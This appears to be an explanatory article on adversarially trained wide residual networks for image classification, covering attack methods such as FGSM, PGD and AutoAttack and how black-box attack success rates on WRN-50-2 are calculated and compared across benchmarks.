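# Adversarially trained wide residual networks and their resistance to black-box attacks

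## Adversarial training and wide residual networks

Adversarial training is a way of making an image classifier harder to fool. In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's weights until its answers match the correct labels of the training photographs. In adversarial training, the algorithm first alters each photograph in whatever way most increases the classifier's error, while keeping the change too slight to affect what a person would see, and then adjusts the weights so that the classifier labels the altered photograph correctly too. Wide residual networks are image classifiers with many channels in each layer, and adversarially trained versions are a standard baseline in robustness research. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a common choice is WideResNet-50-2 (WRN-50-2), whose weights anyone can download. Much of the research on such networks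 is about how well they resist black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see the weights.

### Small changes that add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a given image, they searched for the smallest change that would make a trained network output a label of their choosing. They got AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, to label a set of unrelated pictures "ostrich" without visibly altering them. On handwritten digits, random noise so strong that people could hardly read the result still left about half the images correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large left none.

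To compare attacks, researchers set a limit on how much the attacker may change an image. A computer stores the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. A perturbation budget of ε = 4/255 lets each of those values change by at most 4 levels, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 116 to 124. All the values may change at once, and each may go up or down. The perturbation δ must therefore satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An attack succeeds if δ stays within the budget and the classifier's top answer for the perturbed image x + δ differs from the true label y. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) use a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet because RobustBench, the public leaderboard of defended classifiers, uses it.

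Four levels out of 255 is a very small change to one pixel, but an image has a great many of them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with the simplest classifier there is, a linear score that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The usual ImageNet input measures 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, which makes 150,528 numbers. Suppose the attacker raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε. Each change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

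$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{150{,}528} |w_i| .$$

If the average weight has size m and brightness runs from 0 to 1, an adversarial perturbation with ε = 4/255 shifts the score by about 2,361m. This is the same shift as changing 2,361 inputs of average weight from black to full brightness, with every change pushing the score in the harmful direction. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, typically shifting the score by only about 6m when the weights are equal in size.

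Deep networks are not linear, though, so Goodfellow and colleagues had to assume that they behave almost linearly close to any given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and contradicted it. Many networks compute functions made of linear pieces joined at creases, and the path from an image to its adversarial version crossed more creases than a path in a random direction. The sum above still shows how much room a high-dimensional input gives an attacker, but it doesn't fully explain what happens inside a deep network. The extra creases also give some reason to doubt that one straight step will find the worst point in the budget.

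### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues turned their explanation into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It starts from the loss L, a number that is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability. An attacker who has the weights θ can compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the image, which gives, for every input value, the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose a little. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and takes one full-sized step:

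$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

At ε = 4/255, a pixel of brightness 120 rises to 124 if its gradient is positive and falls to 116 if the gradient is negative. The attack takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the GoogLeNet classifier's label for an ImageNet photograph with a step of 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store.

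Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here α is the step size, S is the set of permitted changes, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest edge. Suppose the pixel of brightness 120 from before is changed in three steps, each two-thirds of the budget, or about 2.67 levels. If the first gradient is positive, the pixel moves to 122.67. If the second is also positive, the pixel would reach 125.33, so the projection returns it to 124. By the third step the other pixels have also moved and the gradient may have changed sign, in which case the pixel drops to 121.33, a correction that single-step FGSM cannot make.

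In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how close PGD comes to finding the highest-loss image within the perturbation budget. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. From this, the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that an isolated worse point could still exist where gradient steps seldom lead.

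### The min-max formula

Adversarial training in its present form goes back to the same paper. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

For one image x with label y, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted change to the image can cause, and the attacker tries to find that change. The expectation averages this worst-case loss over the data distribution D. The outer minimum represents the developer's choice of weights that make this average as small as possible. Ordinary training is the special case in which the image cannot be changed.

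In each training iteration, the algorithm draws a batch of labelled images and runs PGD on each one while holding the weights fixed. It then passes the altered images through the network, computes the loss against their original labels, and updates the weights with one small gradient step to lower that loss. The next batch needs new adversarial examples because the weights have changed and the network may now classify the old ones correctly. Each PGD step requires about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with three PGD steps takes roughly four times the computation of ordinary training.

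Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, partly justifies the procedure. Under certain smoothness conditions, the gradient taken at the worst-case input is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Neural networks break those conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but Mądry and colleagues found in experiments that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training. If the true inner maximum were low for an image, no attack within the budget could succeed on it. PGD gives only a lower bound on that maximum, so a network's learned resistance to PGD is good evidence, but not proof, that it resists other attacks within the budget.

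Researchers had trained networks on adversarial examples before 2017. Szegedy and colleagues mixed a changing pool of them into the training data for a small digit classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM examples, which cut their digit classifier's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error above 86%. The weakness of training on FGSM examples was that FGSM takes only a single step. Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets a network trained this way learns to handle that narrow set of images and has no resistance to PGD. They therefore trained on PGD examples, starting each PGD run from a random point inside the budget.

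They also found that the network has to be large. A small network that could learn digits well from ordinary images gave every image the same label after PGD training. They argued that a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary because it has to separate the boxes of permitted changes around the data points, not just the points themselves. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, they therefore made a residual network ten times wider and trained it with seven PGD steps of 2/255 each, within a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training.

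### What widening changes

A residual network is a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to its own input:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l, W_l).$$

In a residual block, F is a short series of convolutional layers with weights W_l, and the x_l term is a shortcut that carries the input past them. The shortcut makes very deep networks trainable, and early designers used it to build networks that were as deep and thin as possible. In *Wide Residual Networks*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) pointed out that nothing forces any given block to learn much, since the training signal can flow along the shortcuts. They built networks with fewer, wider blocks instead.

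Width here means the number of channels. Each convolutional layer outputs one map per channel, showing where in the image a learned pattern occurs. A widening factor k multiplies the number of channels. The number of weights grows linearly with depth but with the square of k, because widening gives each layer k times as many inputs as well as k times as many outputs. In the name WRN-n-k, n is the number of convolutional layers and k is the widening factor. WRN-28-10 has 28 layers, ten times the original width and 36.5 million weights. Its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 4.00%, compared with 4.92% for a thin network with 1,001 layers.

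WRN-28-10 and the slightly deeper WRN-34-10 belong to a family of networks for small images. These networks have three groups of blocks, with 16k, 32k and 64k channels, and each block contains two 3 × 3 convolutions. At k = 10, the groups have 160, 320 and 640 channels, the same widths that Mądry and colleagues used.

WRN-50-2 has a different design, derived from ResNet-50, a 50-layer ImageNet network from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) that uses "bottleneck" blocks to save training time. A bottleneck block has three layers: a 1 × 1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, a 3 × 3 convolution that works on the reduced number, and another 1 × 1 convolution that restores the original number. The "2" in WRN-50-2 means that only the narrow middle of each block is twice as wide, so it has a different meaning from the "10" in the other names. For example, the last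 block has 2048-1024-2048 channels instead of ResNet-50's 2048-512-2048, according to the documentation for PyTorch's *wide_resnet50_2*. Doubling the middle quadruples the weights of the 3 × 3 layer and doubles those of the two 1 × 1 layers, so the block has about three times as many weights. Zagoruyko and Komodakis counted 68.9 million weights in the whole network, compared with 25.6 million in ResNet-50, and the top-1 error on ImageNet fell from 24.01% to 21.9%.

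Results for adversarially trained WideResNets therefore don't carry over between the CIFAR-10 networks and WRN-50-2. The CIFAR-10 networks sort tiny images into ten classes, usually with a perturbation budget of 8/255. WRN-50-2 sorts inputs with 49 times as many values into 1,000 classes, usually with half that budget.

### Where the robust WRN-50-2 came from

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained the robust WRN-50-2 at Microsoft Research and MIT for *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, a study of transfer learning rather than defence. In transfer learning, which is unrelated to transfer attacks, a developer adapts a network trained on ImageNet to another task with less data. They wanted to know whether adversarially trained networks learn more reusable features, and found that they often do. When they froze the ImageNet weights and retrained only the last layer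 for CIFAR-10, the best robust network reached 95.50% accuracy and the best standard one 81.29%. As networks got wider, the robust ones kept improving at the new tasks, while the standard ones levelled off or got worse.

The training recipe was deliberately plain. Salman and colleagues trained every network from scratch for 90 epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 512 images. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold every 30 epochs. The adversarial examples came from three attack steps of size 2ε/3, the schedule in the pixel example above, which is a weaker attack than the seven steps of Mądry and colleagues. They trained one WRN-50-2 at each of five ℓ∞ budgets, and did the same for two narrower networks. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, fell as the budget grew:

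| Network | Standard | 0.5/255 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.79% | 66.13% | 63.46% | 59.63% | 52.49% | 42.11% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.80% | 73.73% | 72.05% | 69.10% | 63.86% | 54.53% |
| WRN-50-2 | 76.97% | 75.82% | 74.65% | 72.35% | 68.41% | 60.82% |

At 4/255, robust training lowered clean accuracy by about 17 points for ResNet-18, about 12 for ResNet-50 and between 8 and 9 for WRN-50-2. This fits the earlier finding that robust classification needs capacity. After this drop, the robust WRN-50-2 misclassifies nearly a third of clean test images, so a fair count of an attack's successes has to exclude them.

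For most of their transfer-learning experiments, Salman and colleagues used a different set of networks, trained against perturbations of limited ℓ2 norm. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so limiting it still allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to all of them. They trained WRN-50-2 at nine ℓ2 budgets, from 0.01 to 5, bringing the number of robust versions of this architecture to fourteen. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets are on different scales. A perturbation that changes every input value by 4/255 has a Euclidean length of about 6.1, which is more than the largest ℓ2 budget. Readers therefore need to know the norm and budget used to train any "robust WRN-50-2" that a paper names as its target.

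In the Microsoft post *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning*, the team offered all the models for download. The weights are also on Hugging Face, in Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023), where the 4/255 version's file is named wide_resnet50_2_linf_eps4.0.ckpt. This model is convenient to attack because its weights are free, its architecture is standard and its perturbation budget matches RobustBench's. Djilani and colleagues use the 2020 models as a baseline defence.

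### Kinds of attacker

FGSM and PGD, as described so far, are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including its training data, and justifies this strong assumption as a way to test against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but can often submit inputs and read the outputs.

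An attacker without the target's weights has two main options. In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a method such as PGD on a surrogate, a different network whose weights are available, and submits the resulting image to the target. This can work because examples made for one network often fool another, even one trained on different images, as Szegedy and colleagues observed. In a query attack, the attacker submits an image, reads the target's output, adjusts the image and tries again, perhaps thousands of times. Some attacks combine the two. NIST also has a "gray-box" category for partial knowledge, such as access to data similar to the target's training data. Many transfer experiments would strictly belong in that category, since the surrogate and target were both trained on ImageNet, but the research literature generally calls them black-box.

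The inner maximum in the min-max formula covers every permitted change to the image, however the attacker found it, so a network that truly kept the worst-case loss low would also resist black-box attacks within the budget. A black-box attacker chooses from the same altered images as a white-box attacker, but with less information. Mądry and colleagues therefore expected their networks to do better against transferred examples than against direct attacks, and they did. The wide CIFAR-10 network classified 64.2% of images correctly when the PGD examples came from an independently trained copy of itself, and 45.8% under the strongest direct attack.

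## How a black-box attack success rate is calculated

Mądry and colleagues reported robust accuracies of 64.2% and 45.8% for their CIFAR-10 network. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly under attack. Papers on black-box attacks usually report an attack success rate instead, which rises as the attack improves and usually excludes images that the network misclassified before the attack.

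### One result, three numbers

Take N test images x₁ to x_N with correct labels y₁ to y_N. Write f(x) for the label that the model gives an image and x′ for the version of x that the attack produces. The clean accuracy C, the robust accuracy R and the attack success rate S are

$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],\qquad R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } f(x_i')=y_i],$$

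$$S=\frac{\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } f(x_i')\neq y_i]}{\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]},$$

where **1**[·] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The model starts with CN correct answers and keeps RN of them, so the attack overturns (C − R)N. Dividing by the CN correct answers gives the conversion:

$$S=\frac{C-R}{C}=1-\frac{R}{C},\qquad R=C\,(1-S).$$

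*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same success rate for attacks that aim at any wrong label, but defines robust accuracy slightly more loosely, counting every altered image that the model labels correctly. An image that the model first got wrong can therefore raise the robust accuracy if the perturbation pushes it into the right class. Transfer attacks can do this by accident because their perturbations are computed without using the target model, and converting between success rate and robust accuracy is then only approximate.

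*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists a clean accuracy of 64.02% and a robust accuracy of 34.96% at ε = 4/255 for the robust ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues. The leaderboard tests ImageNet models on 5,000 images, so the model classified 3,201 correctly before the attack and 1,748 under AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of four attacks. The attack therefore succeeded on 45.4% of the images that the model had classified correctly (1,453 of 3,201). It lowered accuracy by 29.1 percentage points (1,453 of 5,000) and left an error rate of 65.0% (3,252 of 5,000), though more than half of those errors were present before the attack.

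The leaderboard gives WRN-50-2 a clean accuracy of 68.46% and a robust accuracy of 38.14%, or 3,423 and 1,907 images. The same arithmetic for all three of the 2020 networks gives:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points lost | Attack success rate | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.92% | 25.32% | 27.6 | 52.2% | 74.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 34.96% | 29.1 | 45.4% | 65.0% |
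| WRN-50-2 | 68.46% | 38.14% | 30.3 | 44.3% | 61.9% |

ResNet-18 looks the most robust of the three models and WRN-50-2 the least when measured by points lost, but the other two measures reverse the order. ResNet-18 loses the fewest points because it has the fewest correct answers to lose, so points lost is a poor way to compare models with different clean accuracy. The success rate can also mislead, because it can be lower when a model already misclassifies the difficult images before the attack. Readers therefore need to see the clean accuracy alongside the success rate.

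When the success rate is low, as it often is for black-box attacks on these networks, robust accuracy falls only slightly. A 3% success rate against WRN-50-2 would lower its accuracy from 68.5% to 66.4%.

### Changed answers and wrong answers

Some papers define success more loosely. In *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) define the transfer of an adversarial example as a changed prediction, f(x′) ≠ f(x), without reference to the correct label. The formula in the revised version of Djilani and colleagues' paper does the same. Under this definition, changing a wrong label to another wrong label, or even to the right one, counts as a success.

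The choice of definition matters most for robust models, because they misclassify many clean images and attacks on them rarely succeed. WRN-50-2 misclassifies 1,577 of RobustBench's 5,000 images. Suppose an attack makes it misclassify 49 of the 3,423 images it got right and also changes its prediction on 100 of the 1,577 it got wrong. The usual definition counts only the images the model originally got right, which gives a success rate of 1.43%. Counting every changed prediction among the 5,000 images gives 2.98%, about twice as much.

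Djilani and colleagues appear to have used the usual definition, whatever their formula implies. If they had divided by 5,000, each run's rate would be a multiple of 0.02%. But the skip gradient method, one of their transfer attacks, had a success rate of 1.43% against WRN-50-2 with no variation between runs. That is not a multiple of 0.02%, but it does match the 49 out of 3,423 images in the example above. Their AutoAttack rate for the network, 42.87%, is also much closer to the 44.3% in the table than to the 30.3 points lost. The two definitions agree on images that the model first classified correctly, because any changed answer on those images is wrong.

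### What the attacker may change, and to what end

A larger ε allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, and more, so the best possible success rate can only stay the same or rise. In practice it rises a lot, and it can rise faster for one model than for another. Dong and colleagues found that the order of two defences can change with the perturbation budget or the number of attack steps, so they plotted accuracy against each instead of reporting a single point. For example, Djilani and colleagues attacked the robust networks above with MI-FGSM, a transfer attack that adds momentum to small gradient steps. They measured success rates of 1.28% on ResNet-18 and 1.34% on WRN-50-2 at 4/255, but 12.4% and 10.02% at 16/255.

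Success rates under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets can't be compared directly. Some attacks search for the smallest change that fools the model instead of taking a budget. For these, the researcher counts a success at budget ε only if the change is no larger than ε.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce the label the attacker chose in advance. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 wrong classes and a targeted attack with only one, so targeted success rates are normally lower. Dong and colleagues drew the target class at random for each image. They divided targeted successes by all test images but untargeted successes only by the images the model had classified correctly, so subtracting one rate from the other compares different groups of images.

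A query attack depends heavily on whether the target returns scores or only a label. A score-based attack can track the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a small change moves these two scores from 0.60 and 0.20 to 0.58 and 0.21, the margin falls from 0.40 to 0.37 and the attacker keeps the change. An attacker who sees only labels would get the same label before and after, and couldn't tell that the change had helped. Label-only attacks therefore usually start with an image that the model already misclassifies, often one far outside the budget, and move it towards the original while checking that the label stays wrong.

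### Queries to the target and calls to a surrogate

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, give the score-based attacker two limits:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\ell(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\;\text{ and }\;q\le Q.$$

Here ℓ is the margin, q is the number of queries the attack has used, and Q is the query budget. If the margin is still positive when q reaches Q, the attack has failed on that image. The success rate of a query attack therefore applies to a particular Q, since an attack that fails on an image after 1,000 queries may succeed after 5,000. Queries to a deployed system take time and often cost money, and Byun and colleagues point out that a long series of similar images may make the system's administrators suspicious.

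A transfer attack instead has an iteration budget, which is the number of gradient steps it takes on the surrogate. These steps run on the attacker's own computer, so they use only computing time, and the target's operator can't see or limit them. Each step also yields a full gradient, whereas a query to the target yields at most a list of scores. But the gradient comes from the surrogate, so extra steps make an image better at fooling that model. Beyond some point, they may not help against the target, or may even make the image worse at fooling it.

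Djilani and colleagues report the computation each attack needs as a single number of "model calls" per image, which counts calls to the surrogate and queries to the target together. MI-FGSM makes 10 calls and Admix, which blends other photographs into the image, makes 150, all to the surrogate. BASES combines ten surrogates and uses the target's answers to adjust the weight of each. It runs 20 rounds of 10 steps on 10 surrogates, which adds up to 2,000 calls, but it queries the target only about 20 times. TREMBA first trains a generator, a network that produces perturbations, on several surrogates, and then searches the generator's outputs using the target's scores. It tries 20 candidates in each of about 200 iterations, so it makes roughly 4,000 calls, all of them queries to the target. TREMBA makes about twice as many calls as BASES but about 200 times as many queries.

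The count also covers only the attack itself, not the training of TREMBA's generator on 49,000 images. An attacker trains the generator once and can then reuse it.

An attack's "budget" can mean the number of steps it runs on surrogate models or the number of iterations that query the target. Djilani and colleagues quadrupled the surrogate steps for BASES, and its success rate against the robust ResNet-50 went from 2.83% to 2.56%. For TREMBA, they quadrupled the iterations that query the target, and the rate rose from 3.56% to 5.24%. Only the TREMBA test measures the effect of more information about the target.

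BASES and TREMBA use both surrogates and queries, so their success rates alone don't show how much the queries contributed. Measuring that contribution requires a comparison with attacks that use only the surrogates. *TransferBench* (Brau, 2025) made such comparisons in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that adjusting the attack with queries helped little or not at all.

### Which surrogate, which images, how many tries

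The choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice of attack. When Djilani and colleagues replaced a standard surrogate with a robust one, MI-FGSM's success rate against the robust ResNet-18 rose from 0.98% to 12.44%. A transfer success rate therefore depends on both the surrogate and the target, and a low rate may only mean that the attacker picked a poor surrogate.

The success rate also depends on which images are attacked. Zheng and colleagues found that query attacks need more queries for images far from the model's decision boundary, the border between inputs it assigns to different classes. If researchers keep only the images that several models all classify correctly, they will tend to remove images near a boundary, which will probably lower the success rate at a fixed query limit.

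An attack success rate measured on a small sample depends partly on chance. Croce and colleagues ran two of AutoAttack's four attacks on a robust WideResNet-28-10 in a demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 images, and measured a robust accuracy of 52%. The leaderboard lists 59.53% for the same network, tested with all four attacks on the whole test set. Using all four attacks should have given a lower accuracy, so the 50 images must have been harder to defend than average.

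The demonstration also shows how a best-of-several count works. The network classified 46 of the 50 images correctly. The first attack made it misclassify 19 of these, and the second attack, which ran only on the remaining 27, made it misclassify one more. The combined success rate is therefore 20 out of 46, or 43.5%. The second attack's one success out of 27 doesn't show how well it would do alone, because it wasn't tried on the 19 images where the first attack had succeeded.

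When a test combines several attacks, an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them. Two attacks that each succeed on 3% of images have a combined success rate between 3%, if they succeed on the same images, and 6%, if they never succeed on the same image. Djilani and colleagues report a separate rate for each black-box attack alongside AutoAttack's combined rate for four attacks. This difference in counting can explain only a small part of the gap between them, because the black-box rates are just a few percent.

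### The RobustBlack protocol

RobustBlack is the most direct source of black-box success rates for the robust WRN-50-2. Djilani and colleagues first posted it in December 2024 with twelve attacks, ten based on transfer, plus BASES and TREMBA. The revised version adds two attacks that use only the target model's outputs. Square changes random square patches of the image and needs scores, while SignFlip reverses the direction of randomly chosen pixel changes and needs only labels.

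The main tests use untargeted attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on the 5,000 ImageNet validation images that RobustBench uses. The researchers ran each attack with three random seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation. The standard deviation measures only the randomness within an attack, so it is zero for deterministic attacks and excludes the uncertainty from using only 5,000 images.

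All but one of the transfer attacks take 10 steps of 2/255, so a pixel value can reach its maximum allowed change in two steps, leaving eight for adjustments. The other transfer attack computes a single perturbation and adds it to every image. Square and SignFlip may use at most 1,000 queries per image, about a quarter of what TREMBA uses, so comparing their success rates with TREMBA's at these settings is partly a comparison of query budgets.

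There are three experiments, each with its own surrogates for the transfer attacks:

| Experiment | Targets | Surrogate for the transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard against robust | One standard and one robust ResNet-50 | Standard WRN-50-2 |
| Comparison of defences | Nine robust models, including WRN-50-2 | Standard ResNet-50 |
| Choice of surrogate | One standard and four robust models | Standard WRN-101-2 or a robust variant of it |

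WRN-50-2 is a surrogate in the first experiment and a target in the second. The third experiment, the only one with robust surrogates, does not include it. The transfer rates for WRN-50-2 therefore all come from attacks that used a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and the ResNet-18 result above suggests that a better surrogate would have raised them. BASES attacked WRN-50-2 with a group of ten surrogates and TREMBA with a group of four, all of them also standard models.

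The revision also includes tests at 8/255 and 16/255. At 16/255, Djilani and colleagues repeated the transfer attacks with two and five times as many steps, and BASES and TREMBA with twice the query budget. These repeats help distinguish a weak attack from one that ran out of steps or queries, but 16/255 is four times the 4/255 that the robust networks were trained to withstand.

The two versions of the paper also show how much an attack's settings can affect its success rate. The attack LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, saves copies of its weights along the way, and attacks the copies. In the first version, with two copies per training epoch and a learning rate of 0.05, LGV succeeded on 19.81% of images against the standard ResNet-50. In the revision, with eight copies per epoch and a learning rate of 0.1, it succeeded on 90.11%. Against the robust ResNet-50, its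 success rate fell from 1.61% to 1.33%. The first version's results made LGV look like one of the weakest attacks on standard models, when it is among the strongest.

### Where RobustBlack's figures disagree

Two tables in the revised paper give different success rates for Admix against the standard ResNet-50 at 4/255, one 77.90% and the other 99.95%. The lower figure is more believable because its table also lists 93.04% at 8/255 and 98.28% at 16/255, and it would be odd for Admix to do better with the smallest budget than with one four times as large. The higher figure may come from a run that used the target as its own surrogate, since an attacker with the target's own weights would be expected to succeed almost 100% of the time. Both tables give 2.54% for Admix against the robust ResNet-50, so the conflict affects only the size of the drop from the standard model to the robust one.

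The paper gives two different settings for Square's 79% success rate. Until that is resolved, the figure shouldn't be used in comparisons that depend on the query limit or the perturbation budget.

LGV's reported success rate against the robust ResNet-50 is 1.33% with a WRN-50-2 surrogate and 2.92% with a ResNet-50 surrogate, so the difference between the two figures need not be an error. Most of the other transfer attacks also did slightly better with the ResNet-50 surrogate, although none gained as much.

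The AutoAttack rates are harder to explain. For WRN-50-2, Djilani and colleagues give 42.87%, while RobustBench's accuracies imply 44.3%, a difference of about 49 images. Their rates for the other two 2020 networks are also lower than the leaderboard implies, but their rate for Swin-L, a much more robust model, is higher, at 25.98% compared with an implied 24.5%. Croce and colleagues warn that results can vary slightly with software versions. A weaker or stronger run of AutoAttack would have moved all the rates in the same direction, so a difference in attack strength alone can't be the cause.

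The appendix also has errors in its descriptions. It presents BASES as an attack that starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original, but the main text and the settings describe a search over surrogate weights. Djilani and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers can check the conflicting figures by rerunning the attacks.

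## White-box tests: what the networks withstand when the attacker has the weights

Nobody can calculate the exact robust accuracy of a large network. Croce and colleagues point out that the calculation is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so researchers attack the network and count the images that survive. A failed attack doesn't prove that an image is robust, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, and stronger attacks bring it closer to the true value. The strongest attacks use the network's weights, so white-box tests give the best available estimate of how many images have no adversarial example within the budget.

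### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack applies four attacks in turn, each only to the images that survived the ones before. It begins with APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. APGD starts with large steps and, when progress stalls, halves the step and returns to the best point it has found. Its first run maximises cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. Its second run maximises the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Logits are the raw scores z that a network gives the classes before it converts them to probabilities. In its simplest form, the DLR loss is

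$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{k\neq y}z_k-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The loss turns positive when a wrong class overtakes the correct one.

The denominator makes the DLR loss independent of the scale of the scores. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 5 and the next two classes 3 and 1. The DLR loss is −0.5 and the cross-entropy is about 0.14. Multiplying every score by 10 changes neither the network's answers nor the DLR loss, but it reduces the cross-entropy to about two billionths. The gradient of the cross-entropy can then be smaller than the rounding errors, and an attack that relies on it may fail on an image that the network doesn't classify robustly.

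The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. The fourth is Square, the same score-based black-box attack that RobustBlack includes. None of the four needs tuning by hand, which removes a common source of error, since a badly chosen step size can make a weak network look robust.

### How much AutoAttack misses

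AutoAttack dates from 2020, and newer attacks have lowered its estimates only slightly. In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied images on which PGD raises the loss a lot without changing the predicted label. In one example, a perturbation cut the correct class's probability to 30.25%, but the attack failed because no other class rose above 20.24%. A different perturbation of the same image left the correct class at 34.74% but succeeded, despite its lower cross-entropy, because it raised one wrong class to 57.45%. Their method, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), first lowers the probability of the correct class, then pushes down the lower-ranked classes one rank at a time so that the probability collects in a single wrong class.

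A network's measured robustness can depend heavily on the choice of attack. Liu and colleagues tested a WRN-28-10 trained with MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images. PGD succeeded on 51.50% of CIFAR-10 images and SDM on 58.59%, so a test with PGD alone would have overstated the network's robustness by about 7 points. SDM improves AutoAttack much less, because AutoAttack already combines several attacks. Replacing APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised the success rate by an average of 0.41 points across eight combinations of defence and dataset. SDM's larger advantage is speed. On a robust ImageNet network at 8/255, it reached an error rate of 70.31% in 3.12 hours on one graphics processor, while AutoAttack reached 70.52% in 111.92 hours.

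Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, objected to testing at a single perturbation budget. They combined attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation of each image, which gives robust accuracy at every budget ε at once. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, their largest combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 13 of 30 networks, so AutoAttack was slightly stronger overall.

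The networks' rankings were less stable than their scores. All ten ImageNet networks in the study moved at least two places as the ℓ∞ budget varied. Scionis and colleagues show only one pair changing order above 4/255, so most of the changes probably happen at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy matters more.

### Which networks RobustBench accepts

AutoAttack works best on networks whose gradients it can use. Croce and colleagues therefore accept a network on RobustBench only if its gradients are generally non-zero, it always gives the same output for the same image, and it doesn't run an optimisation loop to produce that output. Coarsely rounding the input breaks the gradient rule, because a small change to a pixel then usually doesn't change the output. RobustBench excludes such designs because they often hinder attacks without removing the adversarial examples. An ordinary adversarially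 trained WideResNet satisfies all the rules.

Developers must also have a public paper on their method and share the weights with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square lowers the robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, since a black-box attack should find little that white-box attacks missed.

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard records the lowest accuracy that anyone has measured for each network, and other researchers can submit stronger attacks. MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after adversarial training, raised the AutoAttack accuracy of the leading WideResNet from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to MeanSparse then lowered the modified network's accuracy to 73.10%, which puts it second on the leaderboard.

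### WRN-50-2 among the ImageNet networks

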